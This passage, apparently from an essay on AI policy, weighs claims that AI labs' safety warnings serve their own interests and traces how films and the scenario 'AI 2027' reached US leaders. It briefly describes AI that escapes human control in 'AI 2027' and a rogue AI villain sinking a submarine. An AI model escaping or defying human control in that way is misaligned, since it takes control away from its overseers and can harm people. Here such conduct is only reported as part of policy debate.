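The argument about China is harder to assess. A delay could do great harm if AI remains controllable and the leading country gains a lasting military advantage. Johnson assumed, unlike Coxon, that AI would remain controllable. Legislators could not tell from the resignation or the Hugging Face attack which of them was right.

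Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Several people answered that the rules would help those leaders. David Sacks said that demanding a preferred regulatory framework as a condition of not building superintelligence would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading firms a cartel, and Huang had suggested a few days before the essay that AI companies were stirring up fear about security to sell security products. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects these comments. Gomez and Huang had interests too, since Gomez competes with the companies he was criticising and Huang's company sells more chips if nobody slows down.

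Dave Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He says the government would impose testing that Anthropic already does. Evaluators with desks at Anthropic would earn far less than the people around them and would soon apply for jobs there. He says bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines.

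This gives legislators a good reason to write the rules themselves, but not to think the danger is imaginary. The stock market also provides some evidence against the theory that the warnings were marketing. AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after the essay, so investors didn't treat it as good news for the industry. But Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, so the fall doesn't show how the essay affected the company's own value.

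Self-interest is a weaker objection to Coxon because he had left. Sacks and Cruz instead shared posts questioning whether he had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI, some of which have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision was his own. If he had planned the post with campaigners, it would count as outreach rather than an independent event, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

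### Films, novels and scenarios

Leaders also pick up ideas about AI from what they watch and read. In the autumn of 2023 the Associated Press reported that President Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Biden signed an executive order on AI that October.

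Reed was there, so the story is probably true, but he didn't say that the film led to the order. Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for months, and seven companies had made voluntary safety promises at the White House the month the film opened. Reed was also explaining a new order to reporters, which gave him a reason to tell a memorable story.

An older case has a better documented chain of events. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), in June 1983 President Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked the country's most senior general whether that could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning officials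 about this danger since the 1960s. Years of reports had failed to bring his warning to the president before the film did. The film was useful because Reagan asked somebody who could find out whether it was realistic, and that person confirmed that it was.

Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, a scenario about superintelligence that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes how AI that automates AI research could escape human control within a few years, during a race between the United States and China. In May 2025, Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, who was Kokotajlo. Vance's own statement in a recorded interview is better evidence than an aide's recollection, but it shows only that the scenario reached him. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out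 of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

In September 2026, Vance said Americans shouldn't be "scared of anything" about AI. He found it a little weird that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse.
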